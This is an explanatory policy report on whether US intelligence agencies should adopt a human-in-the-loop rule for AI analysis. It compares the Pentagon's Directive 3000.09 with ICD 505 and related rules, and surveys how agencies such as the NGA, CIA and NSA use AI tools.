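# Whether US Intelligence Agencies Should Adopt a Human-in-the-Loop Directive for AI Analysis

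## What the Pentagon's human-judgment rule says, and what intelligence analysts do

A human-in-the-loop directive for AI analysis would be a binding rule that US intelligence agencies may not use an AI system's output until a person has reviewed and approved it. The idea is based on Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, which says that weapons that can pick and attack targets must allow for human judgment over the use of force. Intelligence agencies use AI for other work, such as finding objects in satellite images, translating intercepted speech and summarising reports. Their own AI directive, ICD 505, dates from January 2025 and requires that staff be able to reject an AI system's findings. It is still an open question whether the power to reject is enough, or whether someone should have to check the output before anyone relies on it.

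Supporters of mandatory review worry that a wrong AI finding can reach a president or a commander in a report that looks like any other. Opponents reply that analysts already answer for what they write, and that checking every output would use up the time the software was supposed to save. Others would rather spend the effort on testing and auditing the systems.

The argument became more pressing on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but also criticised rival states for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, saw the order as loosening the rules, and complained in *White House Publishes National Security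 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

### The agencies and their director

The US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are independent agencies. Nine others are part of the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite and aerial images. The other seven belong to the departments of State, Treasury, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security.

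Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001, to coordinate the intelligence agencies. The DNI sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, draws up the main intelligence budget, and issues Intelligence Community Directives, which bind all 18 organisations. The DNI does not run the agencies from day to day. The Secretary of Defense keeps authority over the NSA and the NGA, and the 2004 law protects department heads' powers over their own staff. NSPM-11 follows the same division by assigning the DNI and the Defense Secretary to write standard test methods for AI together.

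A DNI directive on human review would cover the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, while no Pentagon policy can cover all three. But each agency's managers would have to carry it out, and a later DNI could rewrite it without Congress's approval.

### From a satellite pass to a finished report

Intelligence work has several steps, and agencies can use AI at any of them. For example, a satellite might photograph a valley where a hostile state may be hiding mobile missile launchers.

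The first step is collection. Someone decides that the valley matters, and the satellite photographs it. Software can help choose where to point the camera next, for instance at a place that has changed since the last pass.

Processing turns the raw data into something an analyst can use. For an intercepted phone call, this means transcription and translation. For the photograph, it means correcting the image and searching it for objects. During the search, an AI system may draw a box around a shape, label it a missile launcher and attach a confidence score.

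The analyst then assesses the shape, comparing it with older images, intercepts and reports from human sources to work out whether it is a launcher, a decoy or a lorry, and what its arrival in the valley means. An AI system can fetch the related reports, summarise them, or propose its own explanation.

The last step is the finished report, an assessment that goes to policymakers or commanders after colleagues and managers have reviewed it. AI can draft the text, shorten it, or answer a reader's questions about it.

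The output of each step feeds the next. An analyst who writes that launchers have appeared at three sites may have worked from a table of detections without ever opening the photographs. A manager who reviews the draft is one step further from them. Some material skips assessment, such as a warning that a launcher is moving into firing position, which can go straight from processing to a military headquarters. So "a person reviewed it" can describe very different checks, depending on who reviewed it and at which step.

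### In the loop, on the loop, and override

Suppose the software has flagged the launcher. With a human in the loop, the flag waits in a queue until an analyst opens the image and approves or rejects it. Only approved flags enter the database that other analysts and military staffs read. With a human on the loop, the flag enters the database at once, and an analyst monitoring the stream of flags can remove it.

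When the analyst is away, the flag is not passed on under the first arrangement, but under the second it may already be on a commander's screen.

Human override is the power to discard the flag, correct the label or stop the software. It can exist alongside either arrangement, but it does not require anyone to look at anything, so it can also exist where nobody is watching. An agency could give every analyst an override button and find that no one had pressed it because no one had opened the image.

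None of this helps with a launcher the software missed, because an approval rule applies to outputs and a missed launcher produces none. People would catch it only if they also searched some of the images the software did not flag.

In weapons policy, the same terms describe a person's part in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so the human is in the loop. An "operator-supervised" weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in, so the human is on the loop. The human is out of the loop when a weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human intervention.

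Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the match is only rough, partly because the category depends on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same holds for the launcher software. Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where the agency puts the queue, and the agency can move the queue without changing the model.

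### What the Pentagon directive requires

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. The policy set out guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful, above all failures that could lead a weapon to attack a target its operators did not intend.

The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the policy inadequate to the dangers but agreed that the revision did not radically alter it. The changes were mostly procedural. The department clarified which office does what, created a working group to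 support reviews, and added its 2020 ethical principles for AI.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The department deliberately left the word "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls it "a flexible term" because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. The research service takes human judgment to mean broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that reading, a commander who sets the area, hours and type of target before launch may have exercised enough judgment,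 even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes it.

Other provisions are more concrete. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. This requirement is the closest to a compulsory human check, but it applies only when the weapon cannot finish within those limits. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must also use it with appropriate care and within the law of war.

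The directive's section on testing requires developers to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adaptive enemy, and to look for unplanned behaviour. They must collect data after the first round of operational testing, and test again when the software changes, to make sure that safety features still work. The directive also requires tests of whether AI components are robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram them with new data, though it leaves the detailed methods to other guidance. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, therefore goes too far in saying that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

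Some weapons also need approval from top department officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it goes into service, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that operators have adequate training. If the algorithms, targets or setting change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

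Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review, though the rest of the directive still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that they aim at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets;
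- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report these waivers.

### What the directive does not require

The 2023 directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop" or require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The department drew up a procedure for approving such weapons, which would make little sense if it had banned them. Horowitz said explicitly in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. A narrower reading in Just Security is that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. Even if that is right, such a weapon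 could be authorised if it passed a senior review.

Officials have publicly misstated what the directive requires. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required the military to keep a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied that he was "simply wrong". Five years later a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be a fair account of how the military has behaved, but the directive does not require it.

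The directive does not cover intelligence analysis. It covers only organisations within the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA. The NSA and the NGA are in the department, but the directive exempts unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Surveillance drones are exempt, as is the software that finds launchers in their pictures.

The boundary is harder to draw when analysis supports targeting. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, bringing them to an operator's attention and ranking them, as long as the operator decides which to attack. An image classifier built into a weapon therefore comes under the directive, but the same classifier doesn't if it is used at the NGA to post flags to a database that targeting staff later consult.

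In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the Pentagon treat software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere. They argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens in the software that merges sensor data and assigns targets. This seems right, but the change would bring little intelligence work under the rule, because software that estimates how many launchers a country owns, or drafts a paper on why the country moved them, doesn't engage targets.

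Yet errors in such work can kill people. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS does not attribute the label to an AI system. Even a directive about weapons that worked perfectly would not have prevented the strike, because people were wrong about what the building was.

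An "equivalent" for intelligence could mean either of two rules. One would copy the Pentagon directive, requiring systems that leave room for human judgment, testing before and after release, senior approval for the riskiest uses, and a way to switch the system off. Under that rule, the launcher software could post its flags without review if the agency had tested it well and an analyst could shut it down. The other rule would require a person to approve every flag. Its supporters often speak as if it would bring intelligence agencies up to the military's standard, but it would be stricter than anything the directive requires for weapons.

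### The 2026 order to revise the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Defense Secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities, respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which combines faster adoption with demands that systems be reliable and controllable. The memorandum leaves open whether the sentence on human judgment should be kept, removed or changed.

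A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that such a short deadline raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that began with "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". His question therefore covers the analysis behind a strike as well as the weapon. Outsiders have little information for judging what a change would do, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the current rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

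No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robotic systems on 30 September, but *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) mentions no revised directive among his announcements. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines that the command's planners set on 30 November. These cover guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not a revised directive.

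The lack of news reports is weak evidence that no revision exists, because the department could have finished one without releasing it, though it published both earlier versions. A law cited by the Congressional Research Service requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

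For now, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's rule is the only one that people outside government can use as a model. If the yearly reviews go ahead, the Pentagon may revise its wording for reasons related to weapons, and an intelligence directive that simply referred to that wording would change too.

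## How the agencies use AI in analysis today

Most of what the public knows about AI in intelligence analysis comes from speeches. Officials describe a tool and usually add that people remain in charge, but they seldom explain who reviews the output or whether that review happens before anyone relies on it. The uses range from search tools that answer an analyst's query to software that produces and sends reports by itself.

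### Searching, sorting and translating

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects covered tasks such as data processing and translation. But The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, describes them as tests, so the 300 may include many tools that analysts never came to rely on.

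The NGA has given more detail. In a May 2025 speech, its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described several text tools (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). The agency's Maritime Safety Office uses one to categorise 1,100 automated messages a day. Another gathers text and images about ports from shipping periodicals, official notices and port websites, and picks out features and events that may matter to navigators. Analysts then judge the port's condition.

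The NSA has long used AI to sort data, and it plans to do more. GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it had used AI for decades. A month later, David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was "looking at how to use" AI to triage far more data. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quotes him as expecting analysts to get "to the nuggets" faster, though he was mostly describing future use.

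Kosiba also promised human review, saying that what the models produce "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" (quoted in Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*). The rest of his sentence was about complying with the law, and GovCIO likewise describes NSA staff giving final approval that AI systems follow laws and regulations. A legal check is narrower than the quotation alone suggests, because it could pass a translation that is lawful but wrong.

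An analyst can reject anything a search or translation tool returns, but one who doesn't know the original language can spot a bad translation only when the English looks odd. When the software ranks an item so low that no one opens it, no one has approved that ranking. William Adkins, the second-ranking official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, said in August 2026 that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this".

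### Summarising

Osiris, a generative AI system built by the CIA, summarises large amounts of open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain. All 18 intelligence organisations use it, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026).

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, has a tool called ChatDIA. Technical experts work directly with military commands to deploy tools like it in as little as three months, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, the technology policy group that hosted Ellis's speech. The DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, said in August 2026 that he wanted machines to take over rote tasks so that analysts could concentrate on analysis. He gave no figures on the agency's progress toward that goal.

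Neither account mentions anyone approving a summary before an analyst uses it. The analyst can object to a sentence that looks wrong, but is unlikely to notice a missing fact without reading the original documents.

Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, told the summit that analysts should be able to experiment widely as long as unrefined output does not reach policymakers. His approach would instead place the human check at the point where analysis leaves the agency, and let analysts use what they like before then. It is unclear how closely any agency follows this advice.

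### Finding objects in images

The objects that NGA analysts look for can be tiny. In a late 2024 talk, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth put their size at about 0.00002 percent of the camera's field of view, a figure he said he had deliberately made imprecise. The agency uses computer vision to find such objects. Experienced analysts label objects in images, and a model learns from the labels to find similar objects in new images.

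The best-known system of this kind is Maven, which began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. The project later led to two products, NGA Maven and Maven Smart System. NGA Maven analyses images and video. Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, combines many kinds of data on a shared map, tracks targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

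NGA Maven and Maven Smart System have both spread quickly, but the published figures count different things. Whitworth said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than double the number in January. By March 2026 all the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US military operations, were using Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had more than 100,000 users by September. Many of them may not be analysts, since the Pentagon also uses the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

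In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over administering Maven Smart System from the NGA by the end of September. That office is not an intelligence agency, so a DNI directive would bind the NGA analysts who work with detections but not the office that runs the software.

People approve some steps in Maven. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how a user turns something on the screen into a detection with three clicks and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and the user selects one. Having a human in the loop here matters a good deal because Maven was the military's main AI platform during the strikes on Iran, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

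Earlier in the process, the output is too large for anyone to click through. Whitworth said the NGA got millions of detections a day and used AI to help sift them. Two million a day would come to 125 for each of the agency's roughly 16,000 employees, including those who never look at an image. So software probably decides which detections a person ever sees. The current director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in April 2026 that automatic detection lets analysts "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". Her statement, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026), leaves open whether analysts confirm each detection.

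Some detections never pass through the agency. A field system called GAMBLER, which the NGA has sent to Army and Marine units for exercises, produces detections on the spot and sends them to soldiers' handheld devices. Whitworth did not mention an analyst checking them first.

### Drafting assessments

The CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. Ellis said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the analysts' thinking. He expects them to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years (by about April 2028), according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

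Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so a tool that drafts them comes closer to doing the thinking than Ellis suggested. An analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion has to decide whether to disagree with it rather than reach one independently. The same assistant would also compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, so software would do part of both the writing and the checking.

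People would still be involved, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). CIA Director John Ratcliffe made a similar point in a June 2026 speech that mostly argued for moving fast and accepting some risk. "Only people can decide which path to follow," he said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). An analyst would presumably sign the finished draft, so this use appears to keep a human in the loop. But neither man said whether anyone would have to check a drafted judgment against the underlying reports.

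The NGA may be heading the same way. Whitworth said in 2025 that it was starting to train leading commercial models on its past reporting, though he didn't say what the models would write.

### Agents that carry out several steps

An AI agent is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. Given a question about the launchers in the valley, an agent might search the archives, translate what it found, compare the images and write an answer. An analyst who saw only the answer would miss several earlier steps where the agent could have made an error.

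Ellis said the CIA plans to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with its officers managing teams of AI agents. This role would probably put officers on the loop rather than in it.

Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by a technologist who attended the speech, describes automated agents that already scan large data streams and flag unusual patterns. Defense One's account of the same speech describes AI tools that would flag trends for analysts to review as part of the planned AI coworkers. The news report is probably more reliable, because the blog post mixes Ellis's points with its author's own enthusiasm.

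The NSA is reorganising around AI and plans a mission centre for it that would be fully running in January 2027, according to Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. The plan does not show which steps the agency would let an AI agent take alone.

### Reports that no person has handled

The NGA provides the clearest case of AI output reaching readers without review. In June 2025 Whitworth told a conference that the agency was sending out intelligence products under a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said the label meant that the product "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He said the people who needed to know this included combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president. He also suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a label.

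The label distinguishes automated exploitation, which means getting information out of an image, from automated dissemination, which means sending the product to its readers. An analyst might study an image and let software distribute the result, or software might do both. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", which suggests that software does both for at least some of them. Software also fills in the label, using information in the product. The agency would not release the template or the full wording.

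Readers can object to these products only after receiving them. Whitworth said the label allowed readers to "possibly ask additional questions". This is human override at most, and the readers may have neither the original image nor the training to interpret it.

He made exceptions for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where he said a human "may" need to double-check. He had described those three areas as the core of the NGA's work in his keynote two weeks earlier. If the exception were a firm rule, it would cover most of the agency's work, and the label would apply to little of it. It seems more likely that he was expressing a preference and that the agency decides product by product.

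Bredenkamp, who took over in November 2025, has been no more specific. On 6 May 2026 she said that "humans remain in the loop on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Her wording implies that people are not in the loop on other decisions, which she did not identify. She promised a framework for an "AI first" agency "very soon" and said it would include AI governance.

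Ellis said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much of the work the AI did. Semafor described the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder called it "fully autonomous". SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted". Legal Tech Monitor linked it to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If that is right, it may have been a report of what a source said rather than finished intelligence. Even if AI wrote the report alone, an officer could have approved it before it left the agency, but whether one did isn't publicly known.

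### What remains secret

There appear to be no public figures on how often analysts reject an AI output, how many of the rejected outputs were wrong, or how many machine-generated products the NGA sends out. Kosiba did not identify the models the NSA relies on. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven in early 2026, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon.

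Outsiders have so little information that they can overestimate or underestimate AI's role. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. Assurances that a human is in the loop are just as hard to check, because officials don't say what that person looks at or can stop.

Bredenkamp told Congress that the data the NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Unless the number of analysts grows as fast, people will see a smaller share of that data, whatever the agency's review policy.

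## What current rules already require of people in intelligence analysis

Officials say little about who checks AI output, so the written rules are the best public evidence of what analysts must do with it. The most important is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Avril Haines signed it on 17 January 2025, in her last days as director. It applies to AI that any of the 18 US intelligence organisations builds, buys or uses. It gives staff the power to override AI findings but does not require them to review those findings.

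Other rules fill part of the gap. Standards from 2015 govern how analysts write and source finished intelligence, whether or not they use AI. A White House framework of October 2024 set extra safeguards for the riskiest uses of AI, which ICD 505 adopted. President Trump rescinded that framework in June 2026, so it is unclear which of those safeguards are still binding.

### Accountability, notice and the power to reject

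ICD 505 covers the role of people mainly in section D.6. Staff "shall remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that come from using AI. If an analyst tells a commander that launchers have arrived in a valley, but the software had mislabelled some lorries, the analyst can't blame the software. Analysts therefore have a reason to check the image before they report. An agency that punished careless reliance on AI might get almost as much checking as it would from a mandatory rule.

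But the clause doesn't specify which staff member is accountable. When software posts a detection by itself, no analyst has yet drawn a conclusion from it. Another section requires each agency to have a process for working out who is accountable for an inaccurate output, so the agency may not know who that is until after the error.

The current debate is mostly about one sentence in D.6, which requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's recommendations or findings "when appropriate". The agency must therefore give staff a way to reject a finding. It would break the rule if it installed software whose labels analysts could not correct, but not if analysts could correct the labels and never did.

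ICD 505 does not define "when appropriate". The natural meaning is that staff may reject a finding when they have good grounds. A manager could also read the phrase as permission to suspend that power to reject findings in some settings, such as when a missile warning has to reach a headquarters within seconds. The Pentagon directive also relies on the flexible word "appropriate".

Reviewers also need a record of how an AI system reached its output, so ICD 505 requires agencies to preserve the trail between the system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". How much agencies can preserve will vary a good deal between a detector that marks a box on one photograph and a language model that has drawn on thousands of reports.

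Recipients of intelligence data must be told, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced it. The NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label is one way of doing this. The requirement is broad enough to cover both a machine translation that an analyst has corrected and a detection that nobody has seen. The notice need not include the model's name, its error rate, or whether anyone checked the output, so the same watermark can appear on reviewed and unreviewed reports.

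An agency may also omit the notice if operational needs, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Those reasons are common in intelligence work, and ICD 505 doesn't require the agency to record that it used the exception.

Only intelligence staff have the power to challenge a finding. A general who doubts that an object in an image is a launcher can ask questions, as Whitworth suggested readers of the NGA's products might, but ICD 505 does not give the general a right to an answer.

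### Audits, the model registry and waivers

ICD 505 gives more detail on managing AI systems than on handling what they produce. An agency must have a process for approving a system for a particular use. It must then keep testing the system for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals it chooses, and give users a way to report bad results.

Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, both for performance and for compliance with the rules, and their own staff must be able to verify the results. ICD 505 doesn't set an interval, require an outside auditor, or require agencies to report the results to the DNI. An audit of the launcher software could compare a sample of its labels with the judgment of experienced analysts and count how often analysts had overruled it. That count would be the best evidence of whether the power to reject AI output has any effect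 in practice, but agencies don't have to make it.

The model registry is a central inventory of the community's AI models. The DNI appoints a chief AI officer for the whole community, who designates the registry and decides what its entries contain. Agencies must then enter every model they have. Staff at one agency can use the registry to learn about another agency's models, though agencies may keep separate registries for models they need to hide from most colleagues. The registry only covers models, so it won't show whether anyone looked at a particular flag before it reached a commander.

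Under a related rule, the NGA would have to give the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice before changing its detector in a way that could seriously disrupt the CIA's work. The notice is useful to analysts who have learned where a model tends to fail, since an update can make that knowledge obsolete.

ICD 505 lets agencies waive, on their own authority, the minimum risk practices it takes from the 2024 framework. An agency must report a waiver within three days to the chief AI officer, who must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The waiver may already be in force by then, and ICD 505 does not explicitly give either official the power to cancel it. The waiver clause covers only the minimum practices, so an agency cannot use it to take away analysts' power to reject a finding.

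ICD 505 also lacks penalties. The chief AI officer is responsible for its implementation, but agencies must report their progress only when that officer asks.

### Standards for finished intelligence

Two older directives, ICD 203 on analytic standards and ICD 206 on sourcing, come closest to requiring people to check AI output. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* dates ICD 203 to 2 January 2015 and ICD 206 to 22 January 2015.

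ICD 203 requires finished analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which include requirements that analysts describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate what sources reported from their own inferences, and consider alternative explanations.

It is hard to do this honestly without examining the AI system's output. Suppose the software gives the launcher a confidence score of 0.9. In ICD 203, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent, but the score doesn't necessarily justify that term, because the software may not be right nine times out of ten and the score may take no account of decoys. To defend "very likely" to a reviewer, the analyst would need to have studied the image, or at least to know the software's record on similar images.

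ICD 206 requires finished products to cite their sources, so that a colleague with the right clearance can find the reports behind a claim. This makes it easier to catch fabricated claims in an AI summary. But citations don't prove that the author opened the reports, and a language model can generate them as easily as text.

A further standard, ICS 206-01, followed on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it tells analysts explicitly how to cite public, commercial and open-source information, including services that run on AI. MeriTalk reports that it also covers generative AI tools. Because the standard is about open information, it does little to govern AI that works on intercepts or spy satellite images.

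Current rules indirectly require an analyst to check the AI output used in a finished report. This duty does not extend to the detections, translations and database entries that AI produces in the greatest volume. It is also hard to enforce, because the editors who review a draft and the evaluators who grade it later usually see only the report, not the AI output that went into it. A well-written paragraph can therefore appear to meet every standard and still repeat a mistranslation.

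### The ethics principles and the statute

In 2020 ODNI issued six ethical principles for AI and a longer guide to applying them. The principle on human-centred use commits the agencies to temper what the technology recommends with human judgment, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties. Under the guide, staff should consider the purpose of the system and the possible consequences of an error, then decide for themselves where in a process a person should be involved.

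The principles began as guidance. ICD 505 gave them more force by making adherence part of the minimum safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. This matters more for a system that flags an American as a possible spy than for one that counts foreign launchers, because a wrong count could contribute to a war without violating anyone's privacy.

Congress has also legislated, mostly on how agencies manage AI systems. Section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, now 50 U.S.C. 3334m, requires the DNI to establish policies on how the agencies acquire, develop and use AI. It covers subjects including monitoring models' performance, auditing them and documenting their training data. It doesn't require a person to approve AI output. A DNI who withdrew ICD 505 would still need policies on monitoring and audits, but could drop the analysts' power to reject findings without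 breaking this law.

### What the 2024 framework added

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (White House, October 2024), or NSM-25, treated overreliance on AI as a separate risk and warned that training might not be enough to prevent automation bias. It also told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider "threats to analytic integrity" when they revised their policies. It gave ODNI 180 days to issue guidance for the intelligence community, and Haines signed ICD 505 after 85 days.

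A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules. It banned some uses of AI and required safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to national security, rights or safety.

One of the Framework's bans stopped agencies from producing and distributing reports and intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let readers recognise them as such. An agency could therefore send out a report that no person had read, as long as it carried the warning. The NGA's label would probably have been enough. ICD 505's notice applies more widely, because it also covers data that AI has merely influenced. But the Framework's ban had no exception for secrecy, and agencies could waive only the safeguards,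 not the bans.

The Framework also presumed that a use was high-impact if AI was the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence. An agency that wanted to work this way had to do several things as well as attach the warning:

- weigh the system's expected benefits against its risks, and not use it unless the benefits clearly outweighed them;
- test the system in realistic conditions;
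- train and assess its operators, including on how it was likely to fail;
- develop ways to reduce automation bias;
- ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI, with clear human accountability and a route for referring problems to senior leaders;
- keep monitoring the system, and have people review it periodically.

Because of the words "and/or", an agency could probably have met the oversight requirement by overseeing a stream of AI-written reports, without anyone considering each report before its release. The periodic reviews covered changes in the system's setting, risks and benefits, and did not require anyone to read individual reports.

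The Framework was stricter about two kinds of analysis close to the use of force. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to identify whether civilians were present, only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care". They also could not remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" suggests that this ban covered some of the intelligence behind such a decision, such as a warning of incoming missiles. None of the other rules in these documents came as close to requiring a human in the loop for analysis.

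An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer first had to find in writing that the safeguard would do more harm than good in one of several ways, for example by creating an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The DNI was supposed to publish the number of waivers in the intelligence community every year, which would have shown outsiders roughly how often agencies set the safeguards aside.

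### After the rescission of June 2026

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum does not require warnings for AI-only analysis, and it mentions human oversight only when it criticises rival states for neglecting it. EPIC complained that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions.

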